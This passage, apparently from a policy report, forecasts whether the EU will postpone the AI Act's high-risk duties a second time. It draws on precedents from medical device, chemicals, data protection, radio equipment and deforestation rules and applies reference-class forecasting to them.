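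The proposal would require less certification instead of allowing more time for it. Certificates would no longer be limited to five years. Notified bodies would examine fewer files for low- and medium-risk devices, some software would drop to a lower risk class, and small manufacturers would pay lower fees. Older "orphan" devices, which serve small groups of patients, could stay on sale after the transition ends if an expert panel confirmed their status and they met certain conditions.

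The bill is not yet law. Member states broadly welcomed it, but in June 2026 they still needed to do more work before agreeing a common position (Council of the EU, 2026). Ireland, which was about to take over the Council's presidency, promised to move quickly, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. In Parliament, the public health committee has kept most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The two institutions must still agree on a common text. If they have not agreed by mid-2027, a short law that only extends the transition again will look attractive, because they have passed such laws quickly before.

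The bill would also move both device laws to the part of Annex I where machinery now sits, so most of the AI Act's high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical AI. The industry tried and failed to get a separate regime in the Omnibus negotiations. MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly May 2026* (2026) says the group will keep pressing its case in the revision of the device laws. If it succeeds before August 2028, the medical device industry, which has the best record of winning extra time, will have much less reason to ask for the AI Act to be deferred.

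### What carries over to AI

Of the reasons for postponing the medical device rules, the threat of shortages applies least to the AI Act. In 2024 legislators justified acting quickly by citing "an imminent risk of shortages" and a possible public health crisis. Laboratories were about to lose existing tests that they needed under the law then in force, but the AI Act exempts most systems already on sale. If standards or notified bodies are late, companies may have to delay new products or major updates, and patients may miss out on improvements, but hospitals will not lose the software they already use.

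The exception is older systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A tax office or police force could then face the same choice as a hospital with an uncertified implant. If shortages ever become a strong argument for delay under the AI Act, it will probably be over the 2030 deadline rather than those in 2027 or 2028.

A backlog of certificate applications like the one for medical devices would affect only some AI systems. Most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves, so they will not have to wait behind 20,000 other applicants. But AI in medical devices and other Annex I products often needs a notified body, and experience with devices suggests that the number of designated bodies is a poor guide to whether certificates will arrive on time. The number for devices doubled from 18 to 36 between 2020 and 2022, and legislators still had to extend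 the transition in 2023.

When deadlines approached in 2022, 2023 and 2024 and companies could not comply, legislators gave them more time. This is the most relevant precedent for the AI Act. Legislators extended the deadline for laboratory tests twice because the first extension was too short. In two of the three cases, they acted at least ten months before the deadline. This supports the view that unreadiness alone can persuade EU lawmakers to postpone rules, although patients' safety was also at stake in every device case.

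Any relief under the AI Act may take a different form. For devices, the legislators could keep the application date and extend the life of old certificates. AI companies have no old certificates, so extending a transition would give them little. To help companies with new products, the legislators would have to move the application date, lighten the duties or rely on lenient enforcement. The three device extensions are still relevant to a forecast, even though they were not deferrals, because some of the pressure that produced them could lead to a deferral of the AI Act.

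The conditions are also worth copying. The Omnibus gave AI companies 12 or 16 months without asking them to show that they had started work. In a second postponement, legislators could reserve the extra time for manufacturers of Annex I products who had applied to a notified body by a set date. This would be harder to do for a company that assesses its own hiring software, because it files no application and an authority would need other proof that it had used the time.

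## Which EU chemicals deadlines held and which moved

The EU has kept some of its chemicals deadlines and moved others, which allows a comparison that the medical device rules do not. The deadlines for companies to register their existing chemicals, in 2010, 2013 and 2018, all held. Public authorities originally had until May 2010 to review the active ingredients of disinfectants, insecticides and similar products, but now have until December 2030. In 2025 the EU also postponed new rules for chemical labels.

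Companies may meet deadlines that depend on their own work, while deadlines that depend on public assessors slip. This would fit the medical device extensions, most of which resulted from a shortage of assessment capacity. The registration deadlines and the review support this explanation, but the label rules do not.

### Three registration deadlines that held

REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) is the EU's main chemicals law. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) by submitting a dossier on its properties and safe use. For substances already on the market, the deadline depended on the yearly volume (ChemistryViews, *21,551 Chemicals Registered on EU Market*). The figures below for the first two registration rounds and the 2018 forecast come from ECHA slides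 by Viñas, and the 2018 results come from Braunschweiler's ECHA slides, *Registration post 2018* (2018).

| Deadline | Tonnes a year | Substances registered | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Over 1,000 | About 3,400 | About 20,000 |
| 2013 | 100 to 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 9,000 |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 | 11,114 (forecast: up to 25,000) | 33,363 (forecast: up to 60,000) |

The phased deadlines spread the work over a decade and covered the highest-volume chemicals first. Small and medium-sized firms made up a larger share of the last round, but the law required less information about low-volume chemicals.

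The rule behind the deadlines was "no data, no market". Musset, ECHA's registration director, explained in *10-year REACH registration journey now completed* that companies had to gather information on their substances to stay legally on the market. Once a company submitted a complete dossier, it did not have to wait for an authority to decide that its chemical was safe, because any detailed evaluation came later.

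Companies registered 21,550 substances over the whole programme, against a forecast of 30,000, and submitted 88,300 registrations, against a forecast of 90,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). The second comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the three rounds in the table add up to only about 62,000 registrations. Some 26,000 must have come from outside those rounds, for example from companies launching new chemicals. In the last round, companies submitted 56% of the registrations that ECHA had prepared for.

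ECHA had kept its high forecast for 2018 because registrations in 2010 and 2013 were "extremely close" to the European Commission's 2006 estimates. But Chemistry World reported after the first deadline that the number of chemicals was 28% below forecast, so whether earlier turnout suggested that the 2018 forecast was too high depends on which forecast and which count one uses. The low turnout in 2018 probably made the deadline easier to keep, and it is unclear whether ECHA would have coped as well with 60,000 registrations.

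ECHA also made exceptions. In 2018 companies filed 672 applications for special treatment, 638 of them because test data would not be ready in time, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). Of the 672 applications, 96 failed or were withdrawn. The other 576 equal less than 2% of the registrations in that round. ECHA could therefore help companies waiting for test data without extending the deadline for everyone else.

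The deadlines were also easier to keep because companies only had to submit a dossier to meet them, and some of the dossiers were poor. According to the Council of the EU, a planned revision of REACH was supposed to improve the dossiers' compliance with the law. Some of the work on getting good safety data therefore continued long after 2018, even though no deadline had moved.

### A ten-year review that will take at least thirty

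Biocides, such as hand disinfectants, rat poison and wood preservatives, kill or repel unwanted organisms. A 1998 directive gave the authorities until 14 May 2010 to examine every active substance already on the market. They assess each substance separately for each product type, so a chemical used in both disinfectants and wood preservatives counts as two "combinations". A company submits a dossier, one member state evaluates it, experts from the other states review the evaluation, and the Commission decides. Until then, products containing the substance can stay on sale under national rules.

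By 2008 the European Commission knew the review would be late. The timetable had allowed two years from dossier to decision, but no evaluation had taken less than three, according to the Commission's *Evaluation of the implementation of Directive 98/8/EC* (2008). Without an extension, every product containing an unreviewed substance would have had to leave the market in May 2010. The Commission asked for three more years, until May 2013, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2008)618* (2008), although it expected the last decisions only in 2014.

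The European Parliament and Council gave it four years, until 14 May 2014. They admitted in the recitals of *Directive 2009/107/EC* (2009) that this might not be enough, but feared that a much longer extension would weaken efforts to finish. They therefore limited any further extension to two years.

The Biocidal Products Regulation of 2012 replaced the directive and removed that limit. It let the Commission extend the review through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that Parliament or the Council can block but does not have to pass. In May 2013, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 736/2013* (2013) extended the review by more than ten years, to 31 December 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1398* (2024) extended it by another six, to 31 December 2030.

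The legislators of 2009 wrote an actual limit into the law, and it lasted less than four years. That is a reason not to rely on the recital in which the AI Act's legislators said they wanted to avoid further delays. However, the Commission cannot move the AI Act's high-risk dates by delegated act, so delaying them again would take a much larger political effort.

The three biocides extensions were transition extensions caused by late preparatory work. They gave the authorities more time to finish that work and let companies keep selling older products in the meantime. None was a deferral in the narrow sense, because the Biocidal Products Regulation's application date of 1 September 2013 never moved.

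### What the pace of the review would have predicted

Anyone could have checked the new end dates against the pace of the work. The table uses the counts closest to each extension, plus one from 2019. The counts come from the European Commission's 2008 evaluation, its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2021) and its draft of the latest extension, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2023).

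| Date of count | Combinations finished | Left | Finished per year since previous count | Finish at that pace | Official end date set around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 5 | 772 | About 1 (since 2004) | Over 600 years later | 14 May 2014 |
| 1 September 2013 | 73 | About 590 | 12 | Early 2060s | 31 December 2024 |
| End of 2019 | 252 | 474 | 28 | Late 2036 | None |
| 1 October 2023 | About 334 | About 392 | 22 | Early 2040s | 31 December 2030 |

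The authorities finished 68 combinations between the end of 2007 and September 2013, or 12 a year. By then they had finished 73 in total, or 11% of the programme, which left about 590. At 12 a year, these would have taken 49 more years. To finish by the end of 2024, the authorities needed to complete about 52 a year, more than four times as many as before. The Commission set them a target of 50 a year.

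The 2023 figures are less certain because the Commission gave only a percentage, 46%, which the table applies to the 726 combinations in the programme at the end of 2019. The size of the programme has also changed, because companies withdrew some substances and the Commission added around 100 combinations in 2018.

These counts also show roughly how many combinations the authorities had finished by each missed deadline. By May 2010 they had finished at most 73, the total more than three years later. By May 2014 they had finished perhaps 90, if they were already working at the pace of the following years. By the end of 2024 they had finished about half.

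In 2008 the pace couldn't be used to predict a finish date, because almost nothing could have been finished yet. Companies had submitted the first dossiers only in 2004, and evaluations were taking four to five years. But the Commission's forecast was also poor. It expected 594 decisions by the end of 2012, and eight months later the authorities had finished 73 combinations.

The 2013 projection was too pessimistic, since the pace more than doubled afterwards, but it correctly implied that the authorities would miss the 2024 deadline. They have averaged about 26 combinations a year since September 2013. *BPR improvement options* (Le Blansch, 2026), a report for the Dutch government, says the review was about half complete in February 2026. If the average holds, the review will end around 2040. The end date chosen in 2013 would then have been about 15 years too early, and the 2013 projection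 more than 20 years too late. Past pace was useful for predicting whether the authorities would need another extension, but not for predicting its length.

Like the previous deadline, the 2030 deadline requires faster work than the authorities have managed. To meet it, they would have had to finish about 54 combinations a year from October 2023, roughly twice their average. Le Blansch, who interviewed 20 people and organisations involved with the biocides rules, writes that the deadline is "again not likely to be met".

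The Commission attributes the delays partly to understaffed national authorities, late data from companies and changes in technical guidance. From June 2018 the authorities also had to apply new criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones, which required more tests. They delivered only one evaluation report in 2018. The Commission wrote to governments, agreed action plans with them and in 2023 offered €10 million in grants, but the deadlines did little to speed up authorities that lacked the staff to meet them.

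One extension can also create a need for others. Companies that had paid for safety studies were due to lose the exclusive rights to their data at the end of 2025. According to the European Commission, that date was meant to give them a fair period to collect compensation from other users before the data opened to everyone. But the review was still running, and the new studies companies had to produce for it would have had little or no protection. In 2026 the EU extended that protection to the end of 2030 as well, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council simplifies rules on biocides*.

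### Label rules postponed because they were about to change

The CLP Regulation, on classification, labelling and packaging, determines which hazard warnings appear on products such as bleach and paint. In 2024 the EU added rules on label format, fuel pump labels, advertisements, online sales, and how quickly companies must update labels. The European Parliament's *Dates of application and transitional provisions for chemical products (Omnibus VI)* lists the original start dates as 1 January 2027 for the format rules and 1 July 2026 for the others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2439* (2025) moved both dates to 1 January 2028, delaying the format rules by 12 months and the others by 18.

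This was a true deferral. The European Commission proposed it on 8 July 2025, and Parliament approved it on 23 October by 441 votes to 108, with 11 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament validates postponement of application dates for revision of ‘CLP’ regulation*. The law entered into force on 23 December, six months before the first of the old dates. That was five and a half months after the proposal, compared with more than eight months for the Digital Omnibus on AI.

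The legislators postponed the deadline for new labels, although companies had to change the labels themselves and didn't need to wait for an assessor. In the recitals, the legislators cited the cost of the new rules and the EU's competitiveness. They also noted that the Commission had already proposed simpler rules, which the postponement would give companies time to prepare for. These reasons had little to do with readiness. The legislators kept the dates for other parts of the 2024 law to protect health and the environment.

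The CLP postponement amended duties that had not yet begun to apply, and Parliament and Council signed it one week after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. This weakens Aholainen's description of the Omnibus as exceptional for amending such duties.

The delay to the chemical label rules also weakens the argument that the EU will narrow the AI Act instead of delaying it again, because simplification was the reason for that delay. If the Commission follows its digital fitness check in 2027 with a proposal to simplify the high-risk duties, companies will be able to argue that they should not have to comply with rules that are about to change, even if every technical standard is ready.

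### The REACH revision was a late proposal

News reports also describe the planned revision of REACH as repeatedly delayed, but the Commission was delaying a proposal, not a deadline already in law. It announced the revision in 2020. In 2022 it postponed the proposal by a year, to the last quarter of 2023, according to Ingredients Network's *EU Commission confirms delay to hazardous chemical reforms* (2022). It then planned the proposal for 2025, but that September its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rejected the draft. A month later the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told ministers there was no timeline, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*. On 27 April 2026 she told members of Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision, according to the National Law Review's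 *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

The new duties never became law and the existing REACH duties continued to apply, so no company gained extra time to comply. Counting this as a deferral of five or six years would badly inflate any estimate for the AI Act.

The case even gives some reason to expect the AI Act's dates to hold, since only the Commission can propose changing them, and it does not always produce the proposals it plans. Roswall argued that it would be wrong to reopen REACH when companies needed legal certainty and predictability. Opponents of a second AI Act postponement could make the same argument. But a proposal that only changes dates is much easier to write than a revision of REACH, as the CLP postponement showed.

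### Do deadlines for assessors slip more?

The biocides review is the best test of the explanation because it set deadlines for both companies and authorities. Companies had to submit their dossiers in four groups between 2004 and 2008, and submitted most of them in that period. The authorities then missed most of their own deadlines. Under the 2013 reorganisation, national evaluation reports for the group of substances with the earliest deadline were due by the end of 2015, but four years later only 77% of the work was finished.

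| Deadlines | Who had to do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REACH registration, 2010, 2013 and 2018 | Companies | Held each time |
| Biocides dossiers, 2004 to 2008 | Companies | Mostly met, for the substances that companies still supported |
| Biocides review, 2010, 2014 and 2024 | National authorities, ECHA and Commission | Moved each time |
| New CLP label rules, 2026 and 2027 | Companies | Both moved in one law |

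The companies' record on biocides is less impressive than it looks, though. They never submitted a dossier for almost half of the combinations they had originally put forward. They could drop a substance that was not worth the cost, an option the authorities did not have. Some of the dossiers the companies did submit were incomplete, which later slowed the authorities down.

There are also few cases. The three REACH deadlines belonged to one programme run by one agency, and the three biocides extensions had largely the same causes, so they are not six independent tests. The CLP postponement is a clear exception.

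Whether a deadline holds may depend more on who suffers when the work is late than on who does the work, because legislators find it much harder to keep a deadline that punishes people for someone else's lateness. A company that missed a REACH deadline lost its own market, and its competitors had no reason to object. When the authorities fell behind on biocides, keeping the deadline would have shut even companies that had submitted their dossiers on time out of their markets, and hospitals might have lost disinfectants.

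New biocidal substances give this idea some support. Companies cannot normally sell them until the Commission approves them, so every year of delay costs the applicant sales. The authorities handled five of the nine approvals up to 2019 without major delays, a better record than for older substances, which companies could sell throughout. But with only nine cases, this could be chance.

Most providers of AI systems listed in Annex III assess their own systems, so the work falls mostly on companies, as it did for REACH registration. But if the standards from CEN and CENELEC are late, a maker of hiring software can say that it is being punished for someone else's delay, even though the law allows it to comply without the standards. Makers of Annex I products that need a notified body will have a stronger complaint, because they cannot sell without a certificate.

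The REACH deadlines also all fell before the EU began its simplification programme in 2025, while the CLP postponement was part of that programme. The registration deadlines show that the EU can keep a date when companies have to do expensive work to meet it, but the CLP vote is better evidence of how the current Parliament and Council treat such dates.

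## Deadlines in EU data protection and connected-device rules

Two of the EU's main data laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Act, began to apply on the dates set in their original texts. Cybersecurity rules for wireless devices began to apply a year late because the technical standards were not ready. A proposed regulation on the privacy of electronic communications never became law.

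These cases are closer to the AI Act than the rules on pacemakers or bleach are, since they concern software and data and often the same companies. They also help show how much standards matter, because the wireless rules relied on harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC, while the GDPR and most of the Data Act did not. CEN and CENELEC are now writing the AI standards.

| Measure | Planned start | Actual start | What had to be ready | Standards or notified bodies? |
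|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 May 2018 | 25 May 2018 | National laws and funded regulators | Neither |
| ePrivacy Regulation | 25 May 2018 | Never | A deal between Parliament and Council | Not applicable |
| Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2025 | Harmonised standards or enough notified bodies | Both |
| Data Act, most duties | 12 September 2025 | 12 September 2025 | National authorities and penalties | Standards for some interoperability duties; no notified bodies |

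### Two laws that started on time

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. It applied directly across the EU from 25 May 2018, but governments had to supplement it with national laws, as Out-Law News' *EU countries told to 'speed up' preparations for the GDPR* explains. Companies also had to prepare, for example to give customers a copy of their data and to report serious breaches within 72 hours. They could do this without a certificate from an outside body or a standard cited in the Official Journal.

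The Data Act gives users of connected products, such as cars and smart watches, access to the data those products generate. It came into force on 11 January 2024, and most of its duties began to apply 20 months later, according to Bird & Bird's *Data Act Tracker*. The legislators gave companies until 12 September 2026 to change the design of their products and until 12 September 2027 to comply with some of the rules on unfair contract terms. Standards can help companies meet the Act's interoperability requirements, which are meant to let data move between different systems, but a carmaker doesn't need a standard to give drivers their data.

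The Data Act kept its deadline even though some of its terms were vague. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025) reported experts' complaints that roles, obligations and definitions, such as data "readily available without disproportionate effort", were unclear. Kroet (2025) reported in *Some national regulators ill-equipped to enforce incoming EU Data Act* that large technology companies also wanted enforcement to start later. Vague rules and pressure from large companies are therefore not always enough to delay a deadline.

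However, the Data Act had business supporters. Fourteen trade groups, including the European Digital SME Alliance and Insurance Europe, urged the Commission to uphold it because their members wanted the data. Few companies other than testing firms stand to gain as directly from the AI Act's high-risk duties.

Kroet also quotes Virkkunen as "fully committed to ensuring a smooth and effective rollout" of the Data Act, which then started on time. Virkkunen gave a similar assurance about the AI Act just before the proposal to postpone it, so such statements are little help in predicting whether a date will be kept.

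### Duties without authorities to enforce them

Enforcement of both laws was delayed. An EU regulation binds companies from its application date, but the power to investigate and fine them often depends on national law. If a national parliament passes that law late, the application date stays the same.

On 14 May 2018, eleven days before the GDPR applied, only four of the 28 member states had taken the necessary national measures, according to Agence Europe's *Only four countries ready for imminent implementation of data protection regulation*. In early June, Fortune (2018) reported that eight countries had not adapted their laws. If the two counts measured the same thing, 16 governments finished in about three weeks. This is possible because many were close to finishing in May, but the two counts may also have used different definitions.

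Many regulators also said they lacked the funding or legal powers for their new duties. In a Reuters survey published by Insurance Journal (2018), 17 of 24 authorities reported this problem, and only five said they had both. Eleven of the 17 expected to get both eventually. The Italian authority had 122 staff and wanted 300. Most respondents planned to act on complaints, and only a minority planned to look for violations themselves. The survey gives only a partial picture because six of the 24 were authorities of German states, and the Irish and British regulators declined to take part.

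The Irish regulator's readiness mattered more than that of most other regulators because Google, Facebook, Apple and Twitter all had their EU headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its EU headquarters takes the lead in supervising it. The Irish authority had increased its staff and budget, but the budget was still only €11.7 million. A single overstretched authority could therefore slow enforcement against a large company across the whole EU.

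The lawyer Gail Crawford told the IAPP that businesses still had to follow the GDPR from the first day, but that it was unclear whether each country's regulator could enforce it without new legislation.

Governments have been even slower with the Data Act. When it began to apply, the Dutch competition authority and the Hamburg data protection authority both said they could not yet enforce it. By August 2026, almost a year later, only six of 21 member states surveyed had designated their authorities, according to Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026). Nineteen of the 21 had done so for the related Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, so governments do seem to designate authorities eventually, though it can take years.

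This record complicates Caroli's argument that late authorities are a bigger problem for the AI Act than late standards. The GDPR and the Data Act both began to apply before many national authorities were ready, so missing authorities are a poor predictor of a deferral. This is probably because a missing authority makes things easier for companies, at least for a while, so they have little reason to lobby about it, whereas they complain about a missing standard because it makes compliance harder. The AI Act's legislators cited both late authorities and late standards in 2026, so it is hard to know whether late authorities alone would have persuaded them to defer the rules.

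### The ePrivacy Regulation never reached a deadline

In January 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation on the confidentiality of electronic communications, including rules on cookies and messaging apps. It was meant to complement the GDPR and apply from the same day, but it was stalled from 2020 as governments disagreed over cookies and the detection of child sexual abuse material (Foo, 2025, *EU ditches plans to regulate tech patents, AI liability, online privacy*). The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. It approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025, and the Official Journal published it on 6 October (European Commission, 2025, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*).

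The proposed ePrivacy Regulation failed, as the REACH revision did, so it does not belong in a count of deferred laws. The ePrivacy Directive, which it would have replaced, stayed in force.

The case shows that a proposal can stall for years. If a proposal to postpone the AI Act a second time stalled in the same way, the high-risk duties would begin as planned. A short bill that changes only the dates is unlikely to stall like this, but one that also reopened the Act's substance could.

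### Why the rules for wireless devices started a year late

The Radio Equipment Directive covers products that use radio waves, such as phones and Wi-Fi routers. In October 2021 the Commission adopted a delegated act that would apply three cybersecurity requirements in the directive from 1 August 2024. Devices would have to avoid harming networks, protect personal data and guard against fraud. The rules covered internet-connected devices, wearables, toys and childcare equipment such as baby monitors, though not all three requirements applied to every device.

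On 5 August 2022, more than nine months after adopting the rules, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by 30 September 2023. That deadline would have left ten months before the duties began.

Manufacturers soon doubted that timetable. In March 2023 ZVEI (2023), the German electrical industry association, predicted enormous market disruption if the Official Journal did not cite the standards in time. Under the directive, a manufacturer without cited standards to follow had to use a notified body. In April the security industry association Euralarm counted four suitable notified bodies, in two countries, according to Euro Security's *Euralarm calls for postponement of the applicability date of the RED DA* (2023). Euralarm expected CEN and CENELEC to adopt the standards at best one or two months before the duties began. It said a nine-month postponement would restore the planned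 interval, but 12 to 18 months would be better.

CEN and CENELEC asked for at least nine more months, and the Commission gave manufacturers twelve. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.7.2023 amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2023) explains that following standards was voluntary, but complying without them would be "very cumbersome". Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted a longer delay, which it refused because the standards bodies had not asked for one. Others worried about insecure devices staying on sale, and some laboratories said they were ready.

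The Commission adopted the deferral on 20 July 2023, over two months before the standards were due. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2444* (2023) set the new date as 1 August 2025. The Official Journal published it on 27 October, after Parliament and the Council had had time to object.

The Commission amended its request to CEN and CENELEC for standards in August 2023. The new delivery date was 30 June 2024, which later slipped to 30 August, according to *CE marking cybersecurity* (Hørthe, 2024), an article from the testing company Nemko. CEN approved EN 18031-1, the first of the series' three parts, on 1 August 2024 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18031-1:2024*, 2024), the day the duties were originally due to begin.

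The Official Journal cited the standards only on 30 January 2025, five and a half months after their publication. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cited all three parts, but with restrictions. A manufacturer gets no presumption of conformity if it lets people go without a password, as the standards allow. Makers of some toys and childcare devices must also ensure that parents or guardians can control access. For devices that handle money, the criteria for secure updates give no presumption, because the Commission judged that none of the listed methods was sufficient on its own.

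A router maker could deal with the password restriction by requiring every user to set a password. A payment device maker had a harder problem because it could not rely on the standard alone for secure updates. Some manufacturers therefore still needed a notified body after the standards arrived. The Commission also issued guidance on applying the standards under these restrictions.

The EU did not defer the duties again, and they began on 1 August 2025, six months after the citation. heise's *Networked devices*, published just after the citation, said that the deferred date could be met.

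The twelve-month deferral turned out to be about right. Without it, manufacturers would have had to comply for six months before the standards were cited. CEN and CENELEC had requested at least nine months. A nine-month deferral would have ended on 1 May 2025, giving manufacturers only three months to use the cited standards before the duties began, and a second request for more time would have been more likely.

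### How closely the AI Act resembles this case

The radio case is the closest precedent for the AI Act. The same two organisations were late with standards for a new area of digital regulation, so the EU moved an application date. Adam Leon Smith also compares the two in a newsletter written before the AI Act's dates moved, and calls the radio case one of the clearest examples of the difficulties that late standards cause. But the cases differ in ways that affect a forecast.

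| | Wireless devices | High-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Certain types of radio equipment | Eight areas of use, plus AI in many regulated products |
| Standards | One series in three parts | Standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity |
| If no standard is cited | The manufacturer needs a notified body | Most Annex III providers still assess themselves; biometric systems and many Annex I products need a notified body |
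| Existing models | New units had to comply | Exempt until a significant design change |
| Who can move the date | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Parliament and Council, if the Commission proposes it |
| When the first deferral became law | Nine months before the old date | Six days before the old date |

The AI standards are harder to write than EN 18031, which could build on existing work, including a European security standard for consumer devices that Hørthe describes as the most used at the time. Smith points out that the Commission has asked for AI standards in areas with no established practice to write down. That makes another late delivery more likely than it was for wireless devices.

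But late AI standards would do less immediate damage. Euralarm feared that manufacturers would have to stop selling existing products as well as new ones, because four notified bodies could not assess them all. A maker of hiring software can keep selling its current version and assess the next one itself. The radio case is therefore a better guide to the August 2028 deadline than to the December 2027 one, because the 2028 duties cover AI in products that often need a notified body.

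Deferring the wireless-device rules was also much simpler politically. The Commission received 45 responses to its consultation, 36 of them from industry, and the member states' experts unanimously endorsed the deferral. Parliament did not have to vote on it, but would have to vote on a second postponement of the AI Act, which trade unions, civil society groups and AI companies all follow closely.

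The most important difference is that the AI Act has already had its first deferral. The radio case is a single example of what can happen after that. Following a one-year deferral, the standards arrived, the Official Journal cited them six months before the new date, and the EU did not defer the rules again. This supports the view that the AI Act's dates will hold if its standards arrive in time, but it is very weak evidence of what the EU would do if they were late.

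If the AI standards also took five and a half months from publication to citation, and companies then had six months to use them, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish them by mid-December 2026 to be in time for the Annex III date, and by mid-August 2027 for the Annex I date.

### The same dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for most products with digital elements, including software, is a second test already under way. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The full Act applies from 11 December 2027, when it will replace the radio equipment rules, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). That is nine days after the AI Act's Annex III duties begin.

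German industry is already asking for more time. Bitkom, the digital industry association, complains in its August position paper *CRA* (2026) that companies are preparing for December 2027 without harmonised standards, guidance or certification procedures. If the main standards cannot be cited in the Official Journal by 11 December 2026, Bitkom wants the duties to start two years after they are cited. A citation on 1 March 2027, for instance, would move the start to 1 March 2029, nearly 15 months later than planned.

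Bitkom is asking for a start date that depends on the standards, with no final date. This is looser than the conditional start that legislators rejected for the AI Act, and they may well refuse again. Only Parliament and the Council can amend the Cyber Resilience Act, unlike the radio equipment rules, so postponing it would require the same procedure as postponing the AI Act. If the Commission proposed a delay in early 2027 because standards were late, it would struggle to explain why AI companies in the same position should not get one.

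## What the past cases imply for a second postponement

The EU has already deferred the AI Act's high-risk dates once, so how often it defers a law a second time is a more useful guide than how often EU laws start late. On a strict count, the EU deferred two of eight such laws again, which suggests a probability of about one in three for the AI Act. Looser counts give a probability as high as two in three. Both second deferrals in the strict count lasted 12 months.

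### Forecasting from a reference class

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information about the case itself, such as a new novel's plot and style, from "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. They argued that people rely too heavily on singular information, and that this is why planners underestimate how long a project will take even when their earlier projects ran late. Even if each possible setback is unlikely, the chance that at least one will occur can be large.

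Their remedy starts with a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to forecast from. The forecaster finds out how those cases ended, makes a separate estimate for the present case, and moves it towards the class average. The less predictable such outcomes are, the further the estimate should move.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Its curriculum expert was then asked how comparable teams had fared, and recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

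Most of the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from construction and infrastructure. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found generally favourable but mixed results. A construction project can run late without anyone choosing to delay it, but an EU application date moves only if officials and legislators decide to move it. Past decisions are still evidence about future ones, but poor evidence if the politics change.

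A narrow class of past delays may contain too few cases to count, while the cases in a broad one may have little in common. The narrowest class for the AI Act would be digital rules that the EU deferred because harmonised standards were late. The only such case in the record so far is the cybersecurity rules for wireless devices. A class of all late EU laws would include cases with no bearing on a second deferral.

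### Which laws count

A law enters the reference class here if it meets three conditions on 5 December 2026:

1. Adopted EU law set a date by which companies had to meet new rules.
2. A later legal act gave a whole group of companies more time, through either a deferral or a transition extension.
3. That later act was final.

The law counts as postponed again if another act later gave more time under the same rules, even if it moved only one of several dates.

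This rule excludes the GDPR, the Data Act and the REACH registration deadlines, because the EU never deferred them. It also excludes the AI Act itself, as well as the ePrivacy Regulation and the REACH revision, which never became law.

Political scientists have also studied how late national governments are in writing EU directives into national law. These delays differ from a postponement because the deadline stays the same and a government that misses it is breaking EU law.

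The medical, chemicals and digital rules supply five laws that meet the conditions. Five more come from other fields, as a wider check.

The EU's deforestation regulation requires companies to show that products such as palm oil do not come from recently cleared forest. Large companies were due to comply from 30 December 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Deforestation Regulation* (2024), legislators postponed the date by a year so that companies, member states and exporting countries could be "fully prepared". They gave the Commission only six more months to classify countries by risk, so that companies would have the list well before their duties began.

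A year later the EU deferred the law again, to 30 December 2026. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* lists the reasons as a smooth transition, a lighter burden on small firms and time to improve the IT systems companies use to file their declarations. The act that postponed the law also cut paperwork, for example by letting small producers in low-risk countries file a single simplified declaration. Parliament approved the act by 405 votes to 242, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ratifies postponement by one year of application of regulation* (2025). At the end of October 2026 the rules were still due to start on 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

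This is the strongest precedent for another delay to the AI Act. A public system that companies depended on was still inadequate after a year's delay, so the current Parliament and Council granted another year.

**Sustainability reporting and due diligence.** The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report on environmental and social matters. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) requires the largest companies to look for and address harm in their supply chains.

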